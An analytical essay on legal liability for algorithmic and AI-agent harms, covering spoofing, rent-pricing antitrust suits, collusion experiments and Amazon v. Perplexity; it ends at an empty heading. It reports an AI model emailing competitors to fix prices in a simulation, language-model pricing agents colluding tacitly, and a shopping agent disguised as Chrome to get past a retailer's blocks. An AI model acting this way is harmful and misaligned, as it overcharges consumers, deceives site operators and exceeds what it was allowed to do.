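Prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, over his part in the Flash Crash while the audit trail was still a plan. Sarao traded E-mini contracts and used software to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices, and he profited from the movement. The London Economic reports that he made nearly a million dollars on the day of the crash.

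| Date | Case against Sarao | Consolidated Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Police arrest him in London on US charges that come to 22 counts, with a combined maximum of 380 years | The SEC has adopted the rule but not approved a plan |
| November 2016 | He pleads guilty to wire fraud and spoofing | The SEC approves the plan |
| January 2020 | A judge in Chicago sentences him to the four months he has already served and a year of home detention | Exchanges are reporting, but brokers have not started |
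| July 2024 | His sentence is over | The exchanges declare it fully implemented |

WatersTechnology's *CAT Needed Now More Than Ever*, written more than four years after Rule 613, used Sarao's case to argue that the market needed an audit trail, but that audit trail would not have included his futures orders. The evidence came from the futures exchange, which knew whose orders they were. According to the US criminal complaint, exchange staff had questioned Sarao about some of his orders as early as 2009.

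It took almost five years to arrest Sarao because investigators had not recognised what the records showed. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* describes them as fairly naive about electronic markets at the time. Sarao was only the second person to face criminal prosecution for spoofing. After his arrest, he showed investigators videos he had made of his own trading and taught them to spot the pattern in the order book, and the government changed its detection software. Prosecutors have since charged more than a dozen other people. A three-year limit on keeping records would be risky for offences like this, since investigators may not know what to look for until the records are gone.

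Sarao admitted that he had placed orders to move prices and not to trade. He did not have to admit that he caused the crash, because neither wire fraud nor spoofing requires proof of that. The law against spoofing came into force in July 2011, so the spoofing charge could not cover the day of the crash. Prosecutors alleged that he had contributed to the crash, but he pleaded guilty, so no trial tested the allegation. The official report had explained the whole event in 2010 without mentioning him.

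News reports were less careful than the charges about his role in the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed", but The London Economic states that he helped trigger it. He agreed to hand over about $12.9 million, his gains from several years of illegal trading, and to pay a civil penalty of about twice that. Neither amount depended on whether, or how much, he contributed to the trillion-dollar fall.

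The case therefore supports either side less than it seems to. Prosecutors did not need the new audit trail, but they did need a log that identified traders, and the exchange happened to have one. They also charged Sarao for his conduct rather than for the crash, so they did not have to prove what caused it. A prosecutor could likewise charge a haulier for deliberately sending a false stock count without proving what the count caused. But D is claiming compensation and would have to connect the false count to the fish.

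### A code for every company

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) came out of the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. Other banks and regulators struggled to work out which of Lehman's many companies owed money to whom, partly because databases listed the same company under different names and codes. The G20 governments supported a common code, and the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) has overseen it since 2014.

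An LEI has twenty characters, and the last two are check digits that catch typing errors. A company applies to an approved issuer, which checks the company's details against sources such as a national company register. The code links to a free public record of the company's official name, address and registration number, and usually its direct and ultimate parent companies. The company must renew the record every year.

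There were over 3.1 million active LEIs on 30 June 2026, according to GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026), and issuers had added about 92,000 in the previous three months. Only a small share of the world's companies have an LEI, and many of those got one only because a financial rule requires it. In the European Union, for example, an investment firm may not trade for a company that lacks a required LEI. GLEIF also reports an overall renewal rate of only 57.1%. A lapsed code still identifies the company, but nobody has recently checked that its address or parent company is correct.

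Regulators can reliably use the LEI to tell that two contracts involve the same company, but it does not show how much that company owes. Archegos, a US investment firm, collapsed in March 2021 and cost Credit Suisse about $5.5 billion. Its banks knew exactly who their client was, but none of them could see how much the firm had bet on the same few shares through the other banks. An identifier also helps only if somebody attaches it to the relevant act. Even if A, B and C all held valid LEIs, a message from their shared login would still not show which of them it came from. An LEI would be more useful if one of the proposed agent identifiers included it to name the agent's owner.

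### How law handles losses that spread

Contagion is the spread of losses from one financial firm to others that traded with it, lent to it or held the same assets. Financial law mostly decides who will bear such losses regardless of who caused them, usually before they happen. People who want courts to rule on AI agents now say that law has long assigned responsibility for harms like this, which describes finance poorly, though it is largely true of pollution.

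Stock exchanges did this on the evening of the Flash Crash, although they had to choose the threshold afterwards. Under their existing rules on "clearly erroneous" trades, they and FINRA agreed to cancel trades at prices more than 60% away from those at 2:40 pm. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that this covered over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. Many other trades at very low prices stood. If a share had been worth $40 at 2:40, an investor who sold it for $15 got it back, but one who sold it for $17 did not. Nobody looked at whether the buyer, the seller or a third trader was to blame.

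Clearing houses have a more developed system. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade, so neither has to rely on the other. Every member deposits margin to cover its own possible losses and pays into a shared default fund. If a member cannot pay, the clearing house first uses that member's margin and fund contribution. It then normally uses some of its own capital, followed by the other members' contributions.

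In September 2018 Einar Aas, a Norwegian electricity trader, defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm. His losses exceeded his deposits by about €114 million. Nasdaq paid €7 million of this, and the other members, who had done nothing wrong, paid €107 million from the default fund. A clearing house can also contain a failure without costing other members anything. When Lehman collapsed, the London clearing house LCH closed out its interest rate swaps, with a face value of $9 trillion, using about a third of the margin Lehman had deposited.

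The size of a member's contribution usually depends on the risk of its own trades, which makes it a proxy much like a drug company's market share. But clearing members agree to the rule in advance and get protection in return, whereas the drug companies had never agreed to pay for one another. D could not ask a judge to impose such a fund on the hauliers after the accident. The operator of their shared channel could have made one a condition of using it, though, and a legislature could create a compensation pool for AI harm.

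Some rules try to stop contagion before it causes losses. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a council of US financial regulators that can designate a company outside banking as systemically important if its failure could threaten the country's financial stability. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company and can make it hold more capital. The council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife under this power, based on its predictions of how their failure would affect others. It did not accuse them of causing a crisis or order them to compensate anybody.

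Courts can review even a regulator's predictions. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation because the council had ignored its own guidance on assessing how likely the company was to get into trouble, and had not considered what the designation would cost. By the end of 2018, the council had released the other three designated companies.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a loss spread across many people in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, although it was. Shareholders who had sold before the merger became public sued, saying the denials had kept the price down. Normally each would have had to show that they had relied on the false statements, which many had probably never read.

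The Court allowed a presumption in their favour by four votes to two. In an efficient market, the price of a share reflects public information about the company, including false information, so anyone who trades at that price indirectly relies on the false statement. The company can rebut the presumption, for instance by proving that its statement did not affect the price. Justice White, dissenting, objected that judges were adopting a new economic theory they were badly placed to assess. The Court kept the presumption in 2014 and let companies contest the effect on the price earlier in the lawsuit.

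This is a court rule about responsibility, and it spares thousands of investors from proving how a lie reached each of them. They must still prove who made the statement, that it was false and, as a 2005 decision made clear, that it caused their loss. The presumption would not have helped anyone sue over the Flash Crash, because the dispute there was about what had moved the price.

A presumption of reliance could help D if D showed that A's agent had posted the first wrong count. The shared inventory record works a little like a share price, because each haulier's agent relies on it without checking where the figures came from. A court might therefore presume that B's and C's agents had relied on A's count, and leave A to prove that they would have reported the same numbers anyway.

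## Pricing software used by competing firms

The hauliers' agents harmed D by getting a stock record wrong, but pricing software can harm people even when it works as its buyers want. If competing landlords all use one program to set their rents, tenants across a whole city may pay more. US courts have been hearing claims like this since 2022.

Suppose two neighbouring buildings both charge $2,000 a month for a one-bedroom flat. If one landlord raises the rent to $2,100, some tenants will move next door, so each landlord has a reason not to raise it. A program that recommends rents for both buildings can remove that reason. If both landlords' private records show that few flats will soon be vacant, the program can use them to recommend $2,100 to each. Each landlord can then accept with little fear that the other will charge less, even if the two have never spoken.

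The same program might also raise rents harmlessly, by correcting the guesses of a landlord who was charging less than the flat was worth. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heon Kim compared US apartment buildings and found that those with pricing software raised rents more than others when demand was strong and cut them more when it was weak, which looks like better guessing. But the rents also fitted a model of coordination better than one in which each landlord pursued only its own profit. On that model, the software cost tenants about $25 a month per flat.

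Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing, prohibits only agreements that restrain trade, so high rents are not illegal in themselves. Competitors can agree through an intermediary without meeting, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. In the software cases, the vendor is the hub and its customers are the spokes. Their identities are known, so the dispute is about whether the customers agreed on anything.

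### RealPage and the data landlords gave it

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed a series of class actions against it and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A group of states and the US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024. They allege that landlords had to give RealPage their current rents, discounts and upcoming vacancies. They also allege that RealPage pooled this information to recommend rents and pushed property managers to accept the recommendations automatically, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield* (2026).

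The renters had no written agreement among the landlords to show the court. In December 2023 Chief Judge Waverly Crenshaw, who hears the class actions in Tennessee, let them proceed because he found it plausible that the landlords had agreed with one another. He reasoned that a landlord takes a risk by giving its private prices to a company that advises its competitors, and that doing so makes sense only if the competitors are giving theirs too.

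Judge Crenshaw applied the rule of reason to the alleged agreement, which meant the renters first had to prove a substantial harmful effect on competition. If he had treated the agreement as illegal per se, he would have presumed that harm without further inquiry. He chose the rule of reason partly because the renters had not alleged that landlords completely handed over their pricing to RealPage.

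No jury has tested the judge's inference. On 5 October 2026, the renters asked him to let them sue RealPage as a class (Monterose, 2026, *Renters Seek Class Cert. For RealPage Antitrust Suit*). On 15 October, he approved settlements in which 41 companies will pay $359,925,000. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that the landlords deny breaking the law and that the case against RealPage continues.

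Nobody had to work out how much each landlord's data had added to anyone's rent, because US antitrust law makes every member of a price-fixing conspiracy jointly and severally liable for three times the whole loss. The Supreme Court also decided in 1981 that a member who pays cannot make the others contribute. Under these rules, a landlord with a good defence may settle because losing would be ruinous, so the $360 million is weak evidence that the landlords conspired.

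The Justice Department settled with RealPage in November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' nonpublic data when its software calculates a rent, and to train its models only on older data, not active leases, according to Rental Housing Journal's *RealPage Agrees to Proposed Justice Department Settlement Over Rent Price-Fixing*. Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) adds that the models cannot be specific to any area smaller than a state. RealPage accepted a court-appointed monitor but paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

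These terms restrict data rather than rents. A monitor can check whether the software uses a database of competitors' leases, but nobody can directly observe the rent a competitive market would have produced.

The settlement did not stop other plaintiffs from suing RealPage. On 1 October 2026 a federal court in North Carolina refused to dismiss the states' claims, according to Perlman (2026), in *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*. Nine states are still suing. The District of Columbia has its own case, but a judge there has cancelled the jury trial set for March 2027. Monterose (2026), in *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*, reports no verdict or new ruling on the merits.

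### Yardi's source code

In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, renters in Washington State sued RealPage's rival Yardi and ten landlords. The renters alleged that Yardi had advertised its software as a way to charge more than a competitive market would allow, that the software worked only if landlords shared confidential data, and that landlords knew this when they signed up. In December 2024, Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to dismiss the case (*Order Denying Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

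Judge Lasnik compared signing up for the pricing software to accepting an invitation to a common scheme. The comparison comes from a 1939 Supreme Court case in which a cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them and asked each to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. The distributors did so, and the Court inferred an agreement from this circumstantial evidence, although nobody could show that they had discussed it with one another.

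Judge Lasnik also went further than Judge Crenshaw by treating the alleged conspiracy as illegal per se. Holland & Knight (2024) calls this a departure from all earlier decisions on algorithmic collusion. But he had to assume at that stage that the renters' allegations were true, and he warned that Yardi might later show that the landlords had provided no confidential data.

Yardi showed something close to that in California. In *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, Judge Michael Markman had let a similar complaint proceed for much the same reasons. The two sides then agreed to start by examining how the software used customers' data, and Yardi gave the renters its source code. According to the order attached to the Alameda County Superior Court's *[Proposed] Final Judgment* (2025), the code could not price one customer's flats using confidential rents that another customer had entered.

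The software did use some competitors' rents. Yardi's staff phoned buildings, posed as prospective renters and wrote down the prices, and a landlord could have the software factor them in. Judge Markman thought this was nearly the opposite of what the renters had alleged, because Yardi took the information secretly and the landlords did not trade it for anything. He ruled for Yardi in October 2025 without a trial.

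The two Yardi rulings are compatible, since one assumed facts that the other found no evidence for. The renters' account of the data was convincing enough for two judges to let the cases continue, but in California it turned out to be wrong. People who want courts to wait for records can cite this error as a warning, but ordinary discovery supplied the record twenty months after the renters filed their complaint, and no court had held anyone liable in the meantime.

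Yardi also benefited from the kind of software it sold, because an expert could read the code and say which data went into each calculation. The code of an agent built on a language model might reveal little about why the agent set a particular price, so a court would need a log of the data the agent had received. A company could still clear itself with a log showing that no competitor's private data reached the agent.

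Source code does not record what people said to each other. Yardi relied on the same code in the Washington case, but the renters there also wanted to know how its employees had allegedly pushed landlords to raise rents, as Monterose (2026) reported in March in *Renters Fight Yardi's Quick Win Bid In Antitrust Case*. On 13 October 2026, a judge largely rejected Yardi's request for an early ruling and let the renters seek evidence from landlords (Riley (2026), in *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*). By 1 December the renters had added more landlords to the case, according to Beck (2026), in *Renters Add More Landlords To Yardi Price-Fixing Suit*.

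Emails, sales calls or contracts may prove an agreement, if there was one. The Washington case therefore has a gap in the evidence that a court can order the parties to help fill.

### The Las Vegas hotels

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, more evidence would not have helped the claim that the plaintiffs appealed. Hotel guests sued several casino hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used Cendyn's software for room-rate recommendations. Both sides accepted that the software did not share confidential information between hotels, and the hotels were free to ignore the recommendations.

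The guests first argued that the hotels had conspired with each other and that each hotel's licence with Cendyn restrained trade. The trial court dismissed both claims. On appeal the guests dropped the conspiracy claim, as Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing* recounts, and argued that the licences, taken together, had pushed up room rates.

In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a challenge to hotels' use of the same pricing software. It held that licensing software that recommends prices does not limit a hotel's freedom to set its own, even if the hotel usually follows the recommendations. The court reasoned that businesses may buy the same service as their competitors, and that getting information from the same source does not by itself make them less eager to compete. It added that hotels would break the law if they agreed with each other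 to follow the recommendations.

The American Antitrust Institute, a research group that favours strong enforcement, asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, arguing in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* that it exempts a common practice that experts agree can raise prices. The International Center for Law &amp; Economics defends the software in its *Amicus Brief*, arguing that it looks at competitors' public prices and recommends a rate, as human managers have always done. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

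The two groups partly disagree about economics, since competitors who share an adviser may compete less even if they exchange no secrets. The Ninth Circuit did not need to settle that question, because it assumed the guests' account of higher prices was true and still found no violation.

### Agents that learn to charge more

The case is harder when each company has its own agent and the companies share neither a vendor nor private data. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They put two simple learning programs in a simulated market, where each repeatedly chose one of fifteen prices for its own product. Each program received the previous round's prices and learned by trial and error which choices earned it the most over time. The programs could not send each other messages,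 and nobody had told them to cooperate.

The economists measured the result with a profit gain, written as

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The gain is 0 if the programs compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a single monopolist. If a company would earn $100 under competition and $150 under monopoly, a gain of 0.85 means that it earns $142.50. The average gain was about 0.85 in the main experiment, 0.64 with three programs and 0.56 with four. A monopolist in this market would charge about 31% more than two competing companies. The programs raised prices by somewhat less than that, which is still a large increase.

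The programs had also learned to punish price cuts. When the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its own price in response. Both prices then went back up over the next several rounds, and the program that had cut first usually ended up worse off. Human cartels use the same threat to stop their members from cutting prices.

It is unclear how much this applies to real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and critics such as Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel doubt that the programs would learn to collude quickly enough to matter. More worryingly, Stephanie Assad and co-authors found that in German local markets with two petrol stations, margins rose only if both stations appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms. But the economists had to infer adoption from price patterns, and they could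 not see whether the two stations used the same vendor.

Pricing agents based on language models do not need the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds in a market like Calvano's. Each agent received past prices and sales, along with notes it had written in the previous round. The instructions asked for long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Both agents charged more than the competitive price. A small change in the wording of the instructions clearly affected the results, and under one version the agents earned close to monopoly profits. Their notes included the aim of avoiding a price war.

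GPT-4 is now an old model, and coordination is easier between two agents in a simple market than among twenty in a real one. Newer models can also collude openly if they can communicate. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had emailed three competitors in a simulated vending-machine business and persuaded them to charge the same prices. This was a single episode, not a controlled experiment, but a log of it would contain what looks like an ordinary price-fixing agreement.

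A log of Fish and co-authors' experiment would show two agents watching public prices, each deciding alone that a price cut would not be profitable. US courts have long allowed competitors to behave like this, and Judge Lasnik repeated in *Duffy* that parallel but independent decisions are not enough for a violation. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair competition without proving an agreement, but when it tried to use that power against parallel pricing, a federal appeals court stopped it in 1984 because the agency had shown neither collusion nor any oppressive conduct.

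So a customer who overpaid because two agents learned not to compete would probably lose even with a complete log that identified the agents' owners and might let an economist calculate the overcharge. Better methods of finding the responsible agent in a log, like those that Zhang and colleagues tested, would not change the result, because the companies have not broken a law. D, by contrast, has a good legal claim but lacks the facts. Anyone who demands identifiers and logs before courts rule on multi-agent harm should first check whether the case lacks facts or a legal claim.

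### Laws about the software itself

Legislators have started to impose new duties. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only rented homes. It targets software that collects rent figures or similar data from two or more landlords, processes the data and recommends rents or lease terms.

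| Rule | What the plaintiff must prove | What the court no longer has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1, price fixing between competitors | An agreement on prices | That the agreement harmed competition |
| AB 325, conspiracy | Use or supply of a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement | Nothing, although the complaint can be less detailed |
| AB 325, coercion | Use or supply of a common pricing algorithm, and pressure on someone to adopt its price | An agreement between competitors |
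| New York's rent law | That a landlord knowingly or recklessly set rents on the advice of such software | A separate agreement between landlords |

AB 325 makes it easier for plaintiffs to reach the stage at which Yardi handed over its code, because they no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. But after that stage, most plaintiffs still have to show an agreement. If the Las Vegas hotels had been in California, their guests would probably still have lost, because the hotels were free to reject the recommended rates.

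New York's law comes much closer to a legal fiction, because it treats landlords who use the software as colluding whether or not they meant to cooperate. It applies even if the data were not confidential. Yardi collected rents from competing buildings by phone and used them in its recommendations, so its software might fall under the law even though Judge Markman cleared the same software in California. RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025, arguing that recommending a rent is protected speech.

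The fiction spares courts a difficult inquiry, but it will sometimes hold landlords liable when their software only improved their guesses. That seems acceptable to the extent that a landlord can avoid liability by using software that relies on the landlord's own records.

Neither law clearly covers the agents in Calvano's or Fish's experiments. New York's law applies only to software that pools data from several landlords to coordinate them, and an agent working for one landlord may be reading only public listings. California's AB 325 applies only to a common pricing algorithm, so a court might have to decide whether two shops that separately instruct the same language model are using one. Even if they are, AB 325 would still require an agreement or coercion.

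Donald Turner, who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in 1962 that a court cannot sensibly order a company to ignore its competitors' prices, and that a judge who ordered it to charge less would become a price regulator. The economist Joseph Harrington replies that software differs from human managers because a regulator can test it. He proposes prohibiting pricing algorithms with certain properties, such as a tendency to punish a competitor for cutting its price.

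An investigator could test for that property as Calvano and co-authors did, by running the company's agent in a simulation, cutting the competitor's price and observing how the agent responds. Logs would become much more valuable under such a rule. They would show which version of the agent was setting prices at the time and, if the agent was a language model, might include its notes about avoiding a price war.

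## Amazon v. Perplexity: a shopping agent that did not identify itself

The pricing programs mostly gave landlords and hotels advice they were free to ignore. An agent made by the AI company Perplexity goes further by shopping in its users' Amazon accounts. Amazon sued to stop it, and in 2026 two US courts disagreed about who was using Amazon's computers when the agent shopped.

The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional part of Perplexity's Comet browser, which runs on the user's own computer. If a user asks for a phone charger under $20, the Assistant can log in to the user's Amazon account, compare chargers and place an order.

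According to the legal publisher SCC Online, Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claims that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause this kind of AI shopping, and that Perplexity resumed it with an agent disguised as Google's Chrome browser. After technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed, Amazon sued in November 2025.

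The companies also disagree about Amazon's motives. Amazon says it is worried about security and a worse shopping experience. Perplexity replied that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, as quoted in *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* (The Indian Express).

### What a browser label proves

Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself through its user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with each page request, usually naming the browser, its version and the operating system. Perplexity could have added a word to the string whenever the Assistant was active, but it declined. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the added word would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

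The string proves very little, because the sender writes it and the website has no way to check it. Anyone with basic technical skills can make a program send Chrome's string. Even Chrome's genuine string is misleading, since it also names Mozilla and Safari because browsers once copied each other's labels so that websites would not block them.

An honest string would still not be an agent identifier in the sense that D needs, because it would name software that many people use and not a responsible person. The signed identifiers in Hood's draft would be much harder to fake. But Amazon hardly needed help to find the people involved, since it knew that Perplexity had made Comet and each purchase went through a customer's account. Amazon could not reliably tell, however, whether the customer or the Assistant had clicked the button.

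A voluntary label also works badly if websites use it to block agents, because a developer that labels its agent honestly loses access to the store, while one that copies Chrome's label may keep access.

### Two courts, two answers

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and on a similar California statute. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond the access it had, and obtained information by doing so. It also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

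On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco found that Amazon would probably win because Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She granted an interim injunction that barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy all the Amazon data its agents had obtained (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later, before it could take effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

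Judge Chesney had a Ninth Circuit precedent. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's social media accounts, and it kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable, even though Facebook users had given it permission. If Facebook could override its users' permission, it seems natural that Amazon can do the same with the Assistant.

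But the lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, called the decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the hacking law to AI agents. The judges in the 2016 Power Ventures case mostly considered whether the company had permission to access Facebook's computers, and assumed that it was the one accessing them. That assumption is much less safe when an agent acts on a user's own machine.

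This point was central to the appeal. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers, according to the Reuters report on Stockopedia. On that view, Amazon should win. Perplexity instead compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It looked closely at how a purchase works:

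1. The user gives the Assistant a task.
2. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions, such as which link to follow, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court thought the clearest account of this came from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), which EFF, a digital rights group, filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the judges found the brief's account consistent with how both companies described the system.

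The court then applied a definition from a 2021 Supreme Court decision, under which accessing a computer means entering it or part of it. It concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not enter them just by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

The court said the Assistant cannot itself be the one that accesses a computer under the statute, because the statute applies to "whoever" does so, and that word covers people and companies. The opinion calls the Assistant, however advanced, "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

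This part of the ruling has attracted the most attention, but it settles less than it seems to. It rules out the Assistant as a "whoever", but nobody could have sued the Assistant anyway. Perplexity certainly counts as a "whoever" because it is a company. If the Assistant is a tool, the court still had to decide whether the user or Perplexity was using it.

The route the messages took does not by itself settle who accessed Amazon's system. Someone who breaks into a bank through a stranger's hijacked computer never connects to the bank directly either, yet nobody would say the stranger broke in. The difference must be that Comet's users asked it to shop for them. The court's answer therefore offers little guidance on an agent that enters a system without a user's instruction.

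Another reason was the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The same statute applies in both lawsuits and prosecutions, so the judges worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary shoppers who had helped Perplexity gain access. They also thought this reading would stretch a hacking law far beyond its purpose.

Amazon's claim under the California statute failed for the same reason, although that law also covers a person who causes unauthorised access. The judges treated the user as the person who caused the access. This part of the ruling is less convincing, because Perplexity's servers choose the steps that lead the browser from one Amazon page to the next, which sounds a lot like causing access.

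Finally, the court weighed the harm on each side. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the judges found this argument weak and abstract. Amazon's security concerns did not convince them either (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*).

### What the ruling left open

The judges decided only what "access" means under the two hacking laws, for this software and on the evidence so far. They wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". A company whose servers contact a website directly, or that controls its agent more closely, might still count as accessing the site. As ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out, the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had proved its $5,000 loss. It also left open whether Perplexity could be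 liable in tort for what the Assistant does.

Developers can take advantage of this distinction. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises them to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. Two agents could then make identical purchases for identical customers, but only the developer of the agent that ran in the cloud would risk liability under the hacking laws. This is a poor way to decide who should pay when an agent does damage, even if it may be a fair reading of "access".

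The ruling also leaves users exposed to possible lawsuits from Amazon. In a footnote, the judges said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Commenting on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue its own customers under those terms or even under the hacking laws, though a retailer has obvious reasons not to.

Contract claims can succeed against a company that has accepted the terms itself. The data company hiQ won an appeal in 2022 in which the Ninth Circuit declined to treat copying public LinkedIn profiles as hacking. But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray. Amazon would first have to show that Perplexity, not just its users, had agreed to Amazon's terms.

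In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon has since amended its complaint in the trial court. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about what Perplexity's own employees did might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim could fit the August ruling well. If employees ran the Assistant on Amazon as part of their job, they were the users, and a court could attribute their access to Perplexity.

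On 1 December a judge dismissed part of the amended complaint but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling allows a different result on phones if the software there communicates with Amazon differently. No court has yet made a final decision on any of Amazon's claims.

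### Would an identifier have changed the result?

Both courts decided who had acted, though they had no standard for identifying agents. They needed technical evidence about how the product works in general, which the parties and EFF could supply. Nobody had to produce a log of a particular purchase.

The two courts also had much the same facts. Judge Chesney, who called the case close, asked whose permission Perplexity needed, while the appeals judges asked whether Perplexity had entered at all. Even if every request had carried a perfect identifier naming the Assistant, Perplexity as its maker and the customer as its user, the courts would have learned nothing new and would still have had to choose between the maker and the user.

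An identity standard could influence that choice if it required each agent to have one accountable owner. Somebody would have to decide whether Comet's owner is Perplexity or the user, and a court might treat the answer as good evidence of who should be liable. The standard would then contain a liability rule, which legislators should debate as such.

The case is a weak precedent for D, though. It shows that a court can choose between the maker and the user of a known agent, but D does not know which of three users' agents sent the false message. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning might at most help the vendor of the hauliers' software, because each haulier had asked its agent to arrange collections. Even that is uncertain because the judges expressly left tort claims aside.

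People who want identification first can also read the case as a warning. Amazon could sue because it had noticed Comet and knew who made it. A smaller shop might mistake Comet for ordinary customers using Chrome. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who’s Really at the Keyboard?*, mention Amazon's complaint that the Assistant's requests resembled ordinary browsing. They advise retailers to improve bot detection and keep evidence of how agents get around blocks. Retailers would have less need for these measures if agents had to identify themselves.

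Identifying agents matters partly because they sometimes place mistaken orders. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox?* describes a study in which Visa tested 22 AI models as shopping agents. They failed in about 43% of runs, and in more than half of those failures they bought something that did not match the customer's request. If a customer denies ordering a $2,000 television, a shop that cannot tell agents from people does not know whether an agent made a mistake, someone used a stolen password or the customer changed their mind.

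Some companies have dealt with this by contract. Best Buy's terms make customers responsible for what their agents do, so the company does not have to find out whether the customer or the agent placed an order. This is simple, but it makes customers pay for developers' mistakes. American Express has chosen to cover certain charges that result from an agent's error, and it needs some evidence that an agent made the purchase to do this fairly.

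The best evidence for tracing a disputed purchase made through Comet would be the screenshots that Perplexity's servers received and the instructions they sent back. If Perplexity had kept these records, a court could order it to disclose them. Amazon objects to the records as a security risk because they contain its customers' private account information. Judge Chesney's order to destroy the agents' Amazon data might have removed some of that risk, but it might also have removed the means of tracing a disputed purchase.

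## OpenAI's agents at RubyGems and Hugging Face

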